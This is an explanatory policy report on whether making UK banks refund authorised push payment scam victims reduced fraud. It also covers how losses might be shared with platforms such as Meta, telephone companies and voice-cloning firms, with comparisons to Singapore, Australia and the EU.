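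In 2023, Zelle began requiring its member banks to repay victims of some impostor scams, though a private rule can be narrow, and Zelle's owners can change it. In 2024, Democrats in Congress introduced the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which would have extended the law to payments that victims were tricked into making and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. The bill didn't pass, but Britain's reimbursement requirement took effect that October. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

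## Did making UK banks repay victims reduce fraud?

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay most people who lose money to APP fraud. Over the following year, the value of domestic scams that were discovered quickly was about a fifth lower than in 2023. The reimbursement requirement probably contributed to this drop, but how much is very uncertain, and more recent figures show losses rising.

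### The rule and the code it replaced

The requirement covers Faster Payments, the system behind most instant British bank transfers, and CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) set the terms for Faster Payments and describes those for CHAPS as "substantially the same" (PSR, 2025). Individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff can claim.

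The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay the refund, though it can pause that deadline while it investigates, up to a limit of 35 business days. The firm that received the stolen money then owes the victim's bank half of the refund, as Linklaters explains. The mandatory refund is capped at £85,000 per claim. The regulator had earlier settled on a cap of £415,000, The Paypers reported. The victim's bank may also deduct an excess of up to £100. On a £2,000 loss with the full excess, the victim gets £1,900 and each firm pays £950.

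A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Gross negligence means falling far short of the "consumer standard of caution", under which customers must take account of clear warnings about a payment, report the scam promptly and within 13 months of the last payment, answer reasonable questions, and agree to a police report. The bank can't apply this standard, or the excess, to someone whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The standard doesn't require customers to recognise a cloned voice. So if better fakes deceive more people, payment firms bear most of the extra cost of eligible claims.

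The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, disputes with genuine traders, or transfers between a victim's own accounts unless someone else controlled the receiving account. It also excludes large companies, so Arup couldn't have claimed even if the fraud against it had taken place in Britain.

Before October 2024, victims relied for refunds on a voluntary code that began in May 2019. By 2022 its signatories handled around 90% of relevant transactions. In 2023 they repaid 68% of what their customers lost, while firms outside the code repaid 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The firm that received the money generally paid nothing. The table shows who bears a £1,000 loss that qualifies for a full refund.

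| Firm | Before October 2024 | Since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's bank, if it had signed the code | £1,000 | £500 |
| Victim's bank, if it had not signed | Usually £0 | £500 |
| Firm that received the money | Usually £0 | £500 |

For a bank that already refunded victims, the rule halved the cost of each scam payment its customers sent, which weakens the case for spending money to stop those payments. The rule put new pressure on firms that had refused refunds and on every firm that held mule accounts.

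### The first year

The PSR hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to find out what difference this made. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) draws on compulsory data requests to 23 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, a survey and 25 interviews. It compares April to December 2023 with the first 12 months of the rule, leaving out the nine months in between because firms were already preparing after the PSR published its final policy in December 2023.

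Victims often take months to report a scam, so a simple count would have understated scams in the latest months. Frontier Economics therefore sorted scams by payment date and, when measuring their value, counted only those reported within six months. In the 2023 period, these made up 80% of the value reported so far.

| Faster Payments scams | April to December 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
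|---|---|---|
| Value, adjusted for the time of year | | 21% lower, or £73m a year |
| Losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |

The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of scams involving small sums, such as sales of goods that never arrive. Some criminals may also have begun asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

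Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The PSR's figure of 88% is higher because it excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Since there was less fraud to refund, the total amount refunded didn't change. Refund rates still varied widely between firms. Former signatories of the code repaid 48% to 94% of losses, and other firms repaid 21% to 45%, though some of this gap comes from how firms record claims.

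### How much of the fall did the rule cause?

The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected British firms to use as a control group, and it judged other countries too different to serve as one. Instead, it checked whether fraud fell most where the rule gave firms the strongest new incentive to prevent it.

Making UK banks repay victims reduced fraud. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut. The pattern was similar for scam payments leaving customers' accounts, which fell by 43% to 88% at the five worst firms, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

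Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Firms singled out for a bad nine months tend to look better later, and those with weak controls had the most room to improve. In October 2023 and October 2024, regulators also extended Confirmation of Payee, the name check, from the largest banks to smaller firms, which probably included many of those with the worst records. Frontier Economics thinks most of the benefit of name checks came earlier, when the big banks adopted them. That does less to rule out an effect at the smaller firms, whose results matter most to its argument. A law that lets banks hold suspicious payments for longer also took effect on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule.

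The interviews help to separate these causes. One firm that had never signed the code told Frontier Economics that its chief executive ordered a review of fraud controls because of the refunds it expected to pay, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". A former signatory said that, without the rule, it would not have taken on major work against mule accounts at that time. These are anonymous remarks to a consultancy working for the regulator, but the industry has been arguing publicly that refunds don't stop fraud, so its members had little reason to exaggerate the rule's effect.

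Estimating how much fraud there would have been without the rule is much harder. The £73 million figure is based on the assumption that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level. Frontier Economics considers this cautious, because online payments were growing and AI was giving criminals better tools. But APP fraud had been falling. Total losses fell from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023, and losses at the 14 largest banking groups fell faster, from £389 million to £341 million. Plenitude Consulting, summarising the regulator's data, reports a further fall of 18% in the first half of 2024 compared with a year earlier. The table shows the results of applying different assumptions to the evaluation's figures.

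| If, without the rule, fraud had… | Fraud prevented per year |
|---|---|
| kept falling as at the 14 largest groups (12% a year) | about £5m |
| kept falling as in the national total (5% a year) | about £45m |
| stayed at its 2023 level | £73m |
| grown in line with the value of Faster Payments | about £140m |

A single year's change is a poor guide to a trend, and some of the early fall may have been a response to the rule, which the PSR had outlined by June 2023. Still, the result depends more on the choice of assumption than on anything the evaluation measured. Firms' extra costs were between £44 million and £56 million a year. On the first assumption, the rule cost far more than the fraud it prevented, and on the last, it prevented fraud worth at least two and a half times its cost.

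The evidence that the rule changed how firms treat mule accounts is fairly strong, since no firm previously had to pay for the money that passed through those accounts. Any estimate in pounds of how much the rule reduced fraud rests on weak evidence.

### Why the banks' own figures went up

UK Finance reported a 19% rise in APP losses for 2025, three weeks before Frontier Economics' evaluation showed a fall. On the day the evaluation came out, UK Finance (2026) said the figures differ because it counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim makes the payment.

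Suppose a customer pays a bogus trading platform every month from January to June 2024, discovers the fraud in July 2025 and has the claim settled that September. UK Finance counts the whole loss in 2025, even though the customer made every payment before the reimbursement rule began. Frontier Economics' main comparison would leave the loss out because the customer took more than six months to report it.

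Such delays are common. Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, told Frontier Economics that its 594 investment fraud clients took up to 18 months on average to report. People who hire a claims firm may be slower than most. But if the figure is even roughly right, the evaluation provides little evidence about investment scams, the most costly type. Many of those victims may also have missed the 13-month deadline for a refund.

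The two sources also cover different losses. UK Finance includes £116 million that left by international transfer or by systems other than Faster Payments in 2025, as well as losses by larger businesses. It also compares 2025 with 2024, when the number of APP cases fell by 20%, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025). UK Finance attributed that fall to better detection and more wary customers. When Frontier Economics re-sorted its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

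Payment dates are therefore better for judging whether scams fell when the rule began, but only for scams that victims notice quickly. Claim dates cover every type of scam but can be a year or more out of date.

Scams that began before the rule took effect are a less convincing explanation for the newest figures. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, and cases rose 25%. An investment scam that came to light in that period after an 18-month delay would have started in the second half of 2024, around the time the rule took effect. Losses to advance fee scams, in which people pay upfront for something such as a loan or prize that never comes, rose 73% to £34 million. This rise accounts for about a quarter of the total increase in APP losses, and victims of these scams probably find out sooner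 than victims of investment scams.

The regulator's data on eligible claims also suggest that fraud was growing again. Firms repaid £173 million in the rule's first year, or about £43 million a quarter, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). They repaid £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most so far, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The first-year average is low partly because the rule covers only payments made after it began, so claims took time to build up, but this is a weaker explanation for a record 18 months after the rule began. The first-year fall in fraud may have been a one-off gain from fixing the worst firms.

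### Did the rule reduce impersonation?

Frontier Economics found that the value of most types of scam fell where it could compare them over time. UK Finance (2026) reported that losses to impersonation scams fell 12% in 2025 and the number of cases fell 11%. These scams usually come to light quickly, often when the bank or the real police say they didn't make the call, so the problem of dating them is much smaller than for investment fraud.

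The fall is hard to credit to the rule, though. Losses to callers posing as bank staff or police fell by an average of about 20% a year from 2021 to 2025. If making banks liable had greatly reduced this kind of fraud, losses should have fallen faster once the rule took effect. UK Finance reported that impersonation losses were down 14% and cases down 16% in the first half of 2025, and the full-year figures imply that the fall slowed in the second half.

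One possible reason is that the banks criminals most often impersonate were already giving refunds under the voluntary code, so the rule added liability only for fraudulent payments they received. Another is that impersonation calls had become rarer, leaving less fraud to prevent. These figures don't separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't, so they can't show whether the rule works better or worse against cloned voices. Someone tricked by a fake family emergency call into making a domestic bank transfer would qualify for a refund, like any other victim of APP fraud.

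### Liable firms bought more detection

Having to refund victims changed what firms stood to lose, and most responded by trying harder to spot fraud. Of the 23 firms, 20 told Frontier Economics they had expanded their own software for monitoring outgoing payments and profiling customers. Around 15 changed their warnings, and about 12 stepped in to speak to customers more often. Eight began holding payments, but only those already flagged as high risk. Fraud detection and prevention made up £31 million to £42 million, or nearly three-quarters, of the added annual cost. The rest went on handling claims, settling disputes and reporting.

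The rule thus changed firms' incentives, and they responded largely with detection. Their software examines the payment and the account, so better voice generators don't by themselves make it less effective. The response is more vulnerable where staff have to change the customer's mind. Firms described specialist teams whose job is "breaking the spell", and a customer who has just heard what sounded like her son crying on the telephone may be harder to persuade than one who has had a text from a stranger.

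Several receiving firms tightened their checks on new customers and turned away applicants they considered too risky, which depends less on catching a scam in progress. Fewer tried to stop stolen money from leaving after it arrived. Under the new rule, receiving firms sent back only 16% of the value of claims, so the refunds come mainly from the firms' own funds.

Making firms liable for repaying victims did less to make them work together. Some firms reported better cooperation on individual cases, but sharing data in real time is useful only if most firms take part, and small firms doubt that they would gain enough to cover the cost. Frontier Economics says that efforts to make such sharing compulsory have stalled.

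Since October 2023 the PSR has also tried to embarrass banks by publishing tables of how much fraud passes through the largest banking groups and how much they refund. Firms mostly used the tables to compare themselves with competitors, and few mentioned them without prompting. Customers didn't noticeably leave the banks that did badly. A few smaller firms felt some pressure from the press or their supervisors, but publication had far less effect than having to repay victims.

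### Careless customers and false claims

Banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. There is little sign of this so far, but the tests are weak. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't been cautious enough. That figure mainly reflects how hard it is to prove gross negligence, which several firms complained about. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for this reason, while others rejected none.

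Low awareness of the rule is a better reason to doubt that moral hazard was large. In a survey in January 2025, only 24% of people had heard of it, and only half of APP fraud victims had asked for their money back. People can't take less care because of a refund they don't expect. But the survey took place just three months after the rule began, and awareness may have grown since.

If moral hazard appears, cheap online purchases are a likely place for it, because a buyer may knowingly risk a suspicious bargain. Purchase scams made up 69% of APP cases in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter, though they cost victims only £66 million. The excess is a partial safeguard, since someone who loses £120 may get back only £20. Firms outside the old code applied it in 93% of cases and former signatories in 53%. The excess gives people almost no extra reason for caution when a caller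 tells them to move their life savings, but someone who believes their savings are in danger isn't thinking about a refund anyway.

Proven false claims are rare. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value as false, which would be less than £2 million on annual losses of £350 million. A few firms suspected a rise in false claims but couldn't prove it. Some must go undetected, but nothing suggests there are many.

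Honest customers faced more questions and delays, mainly when they sent money abroad or to crypto exchanges, or when their bank thought they might be vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. Frontier Economics had limited evidence on the inconvenience to customers and did not estimate its cost. The PSR had forecast a cost of £6 million to £25 million a year.

### Payments outside the rule

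Criminals can avoid the rule by asking for a kind of payment it doesn't cover. After several stable years, losses to international APP scams from personal accounts rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The £39 million increase equals just over half of the measured fall in domestic scams. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed thought criminals had shifted their methods at least partly because of the rule, but nobody could say how much of the increase was due to it.

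Scam payments to crypto exchanges grew more, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, an estimate based on 13 firms with 56% of the market. This growth is less clearly displacement, because it began in early 2023 and interest in crypto was rising anyway. The evaluation's domestic total already includes many of these payments, so subtracting them from the £73 million would count some of them twice. But the total would have left out payments made in slow investment scams, because of the six-month limit.

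The consumer group Which? (2026) also points to a sharp rise in scam transfers between customers of the same bank. These don't pass through Faster Payments, so the bank has no duty under the rule to refund them. This gap is odd because the bank is the obvious least-cost avoider. It holds both the victim's account and the mule's, so it can see both ends of the payment and freeze the money without asking anyone else.

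The exclusions matter for AI impersonation because a persuasive impersonator can steer victims toward payments the rule doesn't cover. A fake bank official can tell a customer that her money will only be safe abroad, and a deepfake celebrity can send viewers to a crypto exchange. A few banks block or restrict crypto payments even though they aren't liable for them, but the rule gives the others no direct financial reason to do so.

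### Was it worth the cost?

Customers gained about £73 million a year, £39 million of it from higher refunds and £34 million from losses that would previously have gone unrefunded. Payment firms paid £44 million to £56 million in extra costs. Frontier Economics therefore puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million if the rule caused the whole fall. To break even, the rule would need to have caused at least 60% of the fall on the lowest cost estimate and 77% on the highest.

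The evaluation then adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, assuming these fell as much as the others. This assumption is generous, given how investment losses have grown in the industry's figures. The evaluation also subtracts the full £39 million rise in international scams. The result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. With the PSR's forecast for inconvenience included, the range is from a net cost of £29 million to a net benefit of £2 million.

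None of this puts a value on distress, which a refund doesn't undo. About 85% of APP fraud victims report long-term effects, and on that basis Frontier Economics estimates that 29,600 fewer people a year suffer them. If the rule did prevent those scams, and sparing one person these effects is worth £1,000, then the rule is worthwhile even at the bottom of the range.

Costs also varied widely between firms, which the national totals don't show. Annual refund costs fell by £14 million at one firm and rose by £18 million at another. For most, any increase was below 0.5% of revenue, but for one it reached 2.6%. Smaller firms feared that the costs would keep out new competitors, though the evaluation found no clear sign that firms had left the market. Some of the burden is deserved, since the rule is meant to make firms pay for the fraudulent payments they receive. Before the rule, firms outside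 the PSR's main reporting group had fraud rates 41 times higher than those of the 14 largest banking groups, according to Plenitude Consulting.

The PSR plans to open a formal consultation on changes in December 2026. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) links the consultation to the uneven refunds the evaluation found and notes that its scope may still change. The PSR intends to ask what should happen to claims that firms can't settle within 35 business days and how to treat "returns from investment", presumably the small payouts scammers use to keep victims investing. It will also reconsider the published fraud tables and may start collecting annual data on which platforms and services criminals use to reach their victims.

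## Should platforms, telephone companies and AI firms share the loss?

Britain's refund rule charges the two banks that handle a payment, but most frauds begin before a bank is involved. UK Finance attributes 66% of APP fraud cases to online sources and another 17% to telecoms. It complains of an "asymmetry of liability", because only banks have to repay victims. The percentages count cases, most of which are small purchase scams, so they don't show where most of the money is lost. UK Finance represents the firms that pay now. But *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* (Seers, 2026) reports that the Payment Systems Regulator, which has no such interest, has also called for technology firms to do more.

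The case for sharing the loss is strongest for platforms that sell adverts, because they can examine an advert before anyone sees it and they earn money from it. A telephone company carries private calls, and the maker of a voice-cloning tool may never learn what a customer does with a recording.

### What a platform gives up by banning a scammer

A bank that stops a fraudulent payment loses almost nothing. A platform that bans a fraudulent advertiser loses that advertiser's money, much as an ad network loses its cut when it rejects a false click. Let R be the platform's profit from an advertiser, K the cost to the platform if the advertiser turns out to be a fraudster, and p the probability of that. A platform that considers only its own costs bans the advertiser when

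pK > R.

Suppose an advertiser brings a platform $10,000 in profit but, if fraudulent, would cost users $50,000. If the platform bears none of that loss and expects complaints and fines to cost it only $8,000, it keeps the advertiser even when it is certain of the fraud. If it also bears half of the users' loss, its expected cost from a fraudulent advertiser rises to $33,000, and it bans the advertiser once the probability of fraud exceeds about 30%.

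### Meta's internal documents

In late 2025, Reuters published a series based on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It estimated that adverts with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

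Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Under the rule above, a platform would choose that threshold if a fraudulent advertiser's cost to it were only about 5% higher than the revenue from that advertiser. A wish to protect honest advertisers could also explain the threshold, but the documents suggest that revenue mattered. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months.

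Advertisers whom Meta suspected but didn't ban had to pay more to win its advert auctions. This works like a fine collected in advance, so it reaches scammers from whom a court could not collect, but Meta keeps the money. If a scammer spends $10,000 on adverts and takes $15,000 from victims, a 20% surcharge cuts his profit from $5,000 to $3,000, so he carries on and Meta earns another $2,000. Only a surcharge of more than 50% would stop him, and honest advertisers who looked suspicious would pay it too.

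Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly when the company tested the higher prices. He said the documents gave "a selective view" and the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to provide a corrected estimate. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reports are an imperfect measure, though, because users had little reason to keep making them. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users.

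Meta's record with Chinese advertisers is better evidence that it could have done more. In 2024, scams and other banned adverts brought in 19% of its revenue from China. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

These totals cover every kind of scam, and the documents don't show what share used AI, though some certainly did. Fortune (2025) describes AI-generated videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, an investment strategist, that lured Instagram users into fraudulent WhatsApp groups. In 2022, Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. Ordinary victims don't have that influence over Meta unless the law gives it to them.

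### Rules in Singapore, Australia and the EU

| | Singapore: Shared Responsibility Framework | Australia: Scams Prevention Framework | EU: Payment Services Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to pay | Financial firms and telephone companies | Banks, telephone companies and some platforms | Banks, which can then recover money from platforms |
| Fraud covered | Unauthorised payments after phishing | Scams in general | Unauthorised payments, and payments to someone posing as the victim's own bank |
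| Trigger | The firm breached a specified duty | The firm failed to take reasonable steps | For banks, the fraud itself; for platforms, failing to remove illegal content they know about |
| Consequence | Payout to the victim | Damages, and penalties of up to A$50 million | Refund to the victim; compensation to the bank |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Main duties start on 31 March 2027 | Not yet law |

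Singapore's framework took effect on 16 December 2024 (Goh and Tok, 2024). Victims can expect a payout if a bank or telephone company has breached its duties, according to Fintech News Singapore. The original proposal from the telecoms regulator, IMDA (2023), and the central bank covered only unauthorised transactions after phishing. But in the first half of 2026, victims sent the money themselves in 80.8% of reported scams, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The framework therefore leaves out most impersonation fraud, including payments to a scammer who uses AI to pose as a relative.

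Fraud software has difficulty distinguishing a deceived customer's transfer from a genuine one, and many of the payments it flags are legitimate, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). One duty under the framework relies partly on delay rather than detection. If payments are rapidly draining a large balance, the bank must block them or hold them for at least 24 hours, which gives the customer time to reconsider.

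Singapore's results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Scam cases fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and losses fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million. Based on the shares reported by the police, cases in which victims sent the money themselves fell by about 12%, while other cases, the only ones the framework could cover, fell by about 22%. The larger fall is consistent with the framework helping, but the framework was in force during both periods, and Singapore was also introducing other measures against phishing.

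Australia's Scams Prevention Framework includes platforms from the start. In May 2026, the Australian Treasury announced that it had designated banks, telephone companies and key digital platforms (Australian Treasury, 2026). They will have to take "reasonable steps" against scams (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework*, 2026). Victims will be able to sue for damages, and the maximum penalty applies to each contravention (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026). The "reasonable steps" standard is close to a negligence rule, so a victim of a perfect voice clone may get nothing if every firm met it.

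Australia's scams prevention framework has no results yet, because only preliminary requirements, such as membership of a dispute scheme, were due to start in 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Australia could already punish banks under older law. Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports a A$35 million penalty against one bank for failings in scam prevention.

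### The gap in Europe's platform liability

The EU's governments adopted the new regulation by 27 votes to none on 29 October, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which Arthur Cox says will be on the twentieth day after publication, so it will apply from October 2028 at the earliest.

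Until then, EU law protects victims of unauthorised fraud but gives no general refund for APP fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish seller who lost about €700 after entering her login details on a fake bank website. The court ruled in October that a bank must refund such a loss at once, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, but can try to recover the money afterwards. The new regulation is less generous, letting a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence investigate first, for up to 15 business days.

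The text agreed by the Council of the EU (2026) adds a refund for consumers tricked into paying by someone posing as their bank. The refund applies only if the impostor used a channel attributed to the bank, such as its telephone number or email address. The Portugal Brief points out that the refund doesn't cover payments to someone posing as a relative, police officer or investment adviser.

This limit also weakens the rule for platforms. They have to compensate banks only for refunds for unauthorised payments and bank impersonation scams. If a platform leaves up an investment advert featuring a deepfake of a celebrity and a viewer sends money to the scammer, the bank normally owes no refund, so it has nothing to recover from the platform.

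Reuters reported a Canadian case in which someone took over an air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports, but the account stayed up for at least a month. A former colleague who thought he was dealing with her lost C$40,000. If this had happened in the EU under the new regulation, the platform rule wouldn't have covered his loss, because he authorised the payment himself.

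Even in cases of bank impersonation, a platform pays only if it knew about the illegal content, or should have realised from the facts it had, and didn't remove it quickly. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* presents this as liability for platforms that ignore a warning. An advert could defraud people for five days, but a platform that removed it within hours of the first report would normally owe nothing. The regulation therefore encourages platforms to act on reports promptly but gives them little reason to look for scams, and it explicitly rules out a general duty to monitor.

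Another provision may help more victims of AI impersonation because it applies regardless of whom the offender impersonated. It requires a bank to refund a payment if the bank can't show that both it and the receiving bank monitored the transaction for fraud. But the provision doesn't penalise a bank for running a poor detector.

Technology firms object that they are paying for other industries' failures. In Finextra, the trade group CCIA Europe calls the approach "dangerous and misguided" and says the approach favors banks and telephone companies. The complaint about telephone companies is partly justified, because the regulation gives them new duties to prevent impersonation but leaves any claim by a bank against them to national law.

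### Checking who is advertising

A platform that checks its advertisers' identities can stop some scams without recognising a fake video. To buy most adverts on Meta, a customer has needed little more than an account with a name and birthdate. Reuters reported that Meta put the cost of verifying all advertisers at about $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8% of its total revenue from advertisers it would have to block. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the total would be up to about $9.9 billion.

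Meta also estimated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, nearly as much as verification would cost worldwide. Verification would prevent only some of those losses, though, so Meta might not adopt it voluntarily even if it were liable.

Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says its stricter rules cut investment scam adverts by 96% and identity impersonation by 94% over a year. In its own tests, Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam adverts by at most 29% in Taiwan and Singapore.

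Meta's figure is the better guide to what verification does by itself, though both Meta and Taiwan have an interest in their own numbers. Taiwan also scans adverts with its own AI system and runs a portal where people can report scams, so its figures reflect more than identity checks. Those figures also cover particular types of scam over a longer period.

Much of the fraud also moved to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the adverts more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen, and Meta recouped much of the lost revenue that way. Its staff wrote that the harm moved with the adverts, and that verification would have to apply everywhere to prevent this. A country that verifies advertisers can therefore protect its own residents while exposing people abroad to more fraud.

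Jeff Horwitz of Reuters placed adverts promising a return of 10% a week. Meta wouldn't let him target Taiwan or Singapore, but it showed the adverts to more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. He rented access to advertising accounts through intermediaries, for a signup fee of $30 or less each. Rented accounts, like mule accounts at a bank, let a scammer transact under someone else's name. A consultancy hired by Meta also found that advertisers used AI to generate fake identity documents, so verification still depends partly on detecting fakes.

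Singapore has gone beyond identity checks by ordering Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. In August 2026 it also issued stricter codes for large online services, and the government has proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for breaking them. The Singapore Police Force credits such safeguards with helping to reduce scams, but cases involving the designated services fell by 14.1%, almost exactly the same percentage as scams overall, so these figures don't show that the platform rules had any effect of their own. The August codes came too late to affect the figures.

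Britain has relied more on voluntary commitments. Seers reported that Meta promised to block illegal adverts for high-risk investments but has repeatedly failed to do so. In a trial with one large platform, UK Finance found that sharing intelligence raised the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. A starting rate of 40%, for example, would have risen to 52%. Neither source measures the effect of identity checks in Britain.

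The EU regulation will require the largest platforms and search engines to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation. They must make "best efforts" to check it, for example against official registers, and refuse advertisers who provide none. A more realistic deepfake doesn't help an advertiser who has no authorisation to show. But a scammer could copy a genuine firm's authorisation number, or disguise the advert as a news story about a celebrity. The platform would have to recognise that the disguised advert was selling an investment.

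### Telephone companies

A telephone company can't identify a scam call without listening to it, but it controls who gets a number and which number appears on the victim's screen. Singapore has limited each subscriber to ten postpaid SIM cards since February 2026, and its police disrupted 47,500 mobile lines linked to scams in the first half of the year. The EU regulation will require telephone companies to take measures against false caller numbers.

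These duties suggest a sensible limit to liability. If a call falsely displays a bank's number, the telephone companies are in the best position to stop it, and the victim has little chance of noticing. If an offender uses a cloned voice on a correctly registered line, the companies have no warning unless someone has already reported the number.

Sharing losses needn't make calls much more expensive. In the earlier example, 100 of every million calls were fraudulent. If one in 50 of those succeeded and the average loss was £2,000, fraud would cost victims £4,000 per million calls. A telephone company that bore half of this would pay 0.2p per call. The greater danger is that the company would block honest callers to avoid even that cost. Convo fears this will happen to deaf people who use its relay service.

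A bank may also have a cheaper way to prevent some of these frauds. Singapore's major retail banks now send a notification through their apps when they call a customer. If a caller claims to be from the bank and no notification appears, the customer has reason to hang up, even if the voice is convincing.

### Makers of voice-cloning tools

A company that runs a voice-cloning service can ask for proof that the speaker agrees. For example, it can make the speaker read out a random sentence and check that the voice matches the recording to be cloned. Someone who has only a YouTube clip of a finance chief can't supply that sentence directly, but he could produce it with another cloning tool that doesn't run this check. The test could also exclude someone who has lost her voice to illness and wants to recreate it from old recordings.

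In 2025, the American group Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Liability could give such companies a reason to add a consent check. Suppose that one clone in 10,000 costs a victim $4,000. A company that bore every such loss would pay an average of 40 cents per clone. A ten-cent check that prevented half of the misuse would reduce that average by 20 cents, leaving the company 10 cents better off per clone.

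In February 2024, the FTC proposed making it illegal to supply goods or services that the supplier knows, or has reason to know, someone will use for unlawful impersonation. The words "reason to know" would matter most, because a speech service receives the script as well as the voice sample. A company that produced hundreds of pleas for bail money in different cloned voices would struggle to claim ignorance, though a single such script might be for legitimate use, such as by a novelist.

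General-purpose tools provide weaker clues of fraud. Workers in the scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT mainly to translate and polish messages, which honest customers also do. Making a supplier liable for every harmful message it translated could lead it to refuse many ordinary requests.

The most serious objection is that offenders can run open models on their own computers, which also lets them avoid watermarks. They can remove any built-in checks, and the developer never sees the script or the recording. If hosted services made 80% of the cloned voices used in fraud, and three-quarters of the offenders they turned away switched to open software, perfect checks would prevent only 20% of voice-cloning frauds. Making developers liable would make it more expensive to publish open models for honest users but wouldn't recall copies already in circulation.

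This objection doesn't apply when the platform itself provides the AI tool. As Horwitz prepared his test adverts, Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variants, with new images and slogans such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta could see both the investment claim and what its software added, and it could have stopped the advert then or before selling the advertising space.

### Over-removal, shared blame and small firms

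A platform that has to pay for scams will remove more honest adverts by mistake. In the example at the start, sharing the loss lowered the threshold for a ban to a 30% probability that the advertiser is a scammer, so about 70% of advertisers just above it would be honest. A small shop that depends on Instagram could lose most of its customers if it were wrongly banned, so it needs a quick way to appeal to a person.

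False alarms should still be less common with adverts than with telephone calls because, as with clicks, a larger share of adverts are fraudulent. Fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms about calls were correct, but 65% of its alarms about adverts would be correct even if only 2% of adverts were scams. Over-removal is therefore a stronger argument against automatically blocking calls than against screening adverts.

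Splitting losses among too many firms can also leave none of them with enough reason to act. In the earlier example, a bank that bore a fifth of losses declined a £1 million control that would have prevented £3 million in losses. If two banks, a platform, a telephone company and an AI firm each bore a fifth, all five would decline it. With n equal shares, a firm will pay for a control alone only if it prevents losses of more than n times its cost.

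Charging the whole loss to a firm that breached a clear duty avoids this problem, but firms may then argue for months over who was at fault. Australia plans to use one external complaints body for all three industries, according to the Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025). It has also proposed automatic compensation for verified losses below A$3,000, so victims could receive the money before the firms settle who was at fault.

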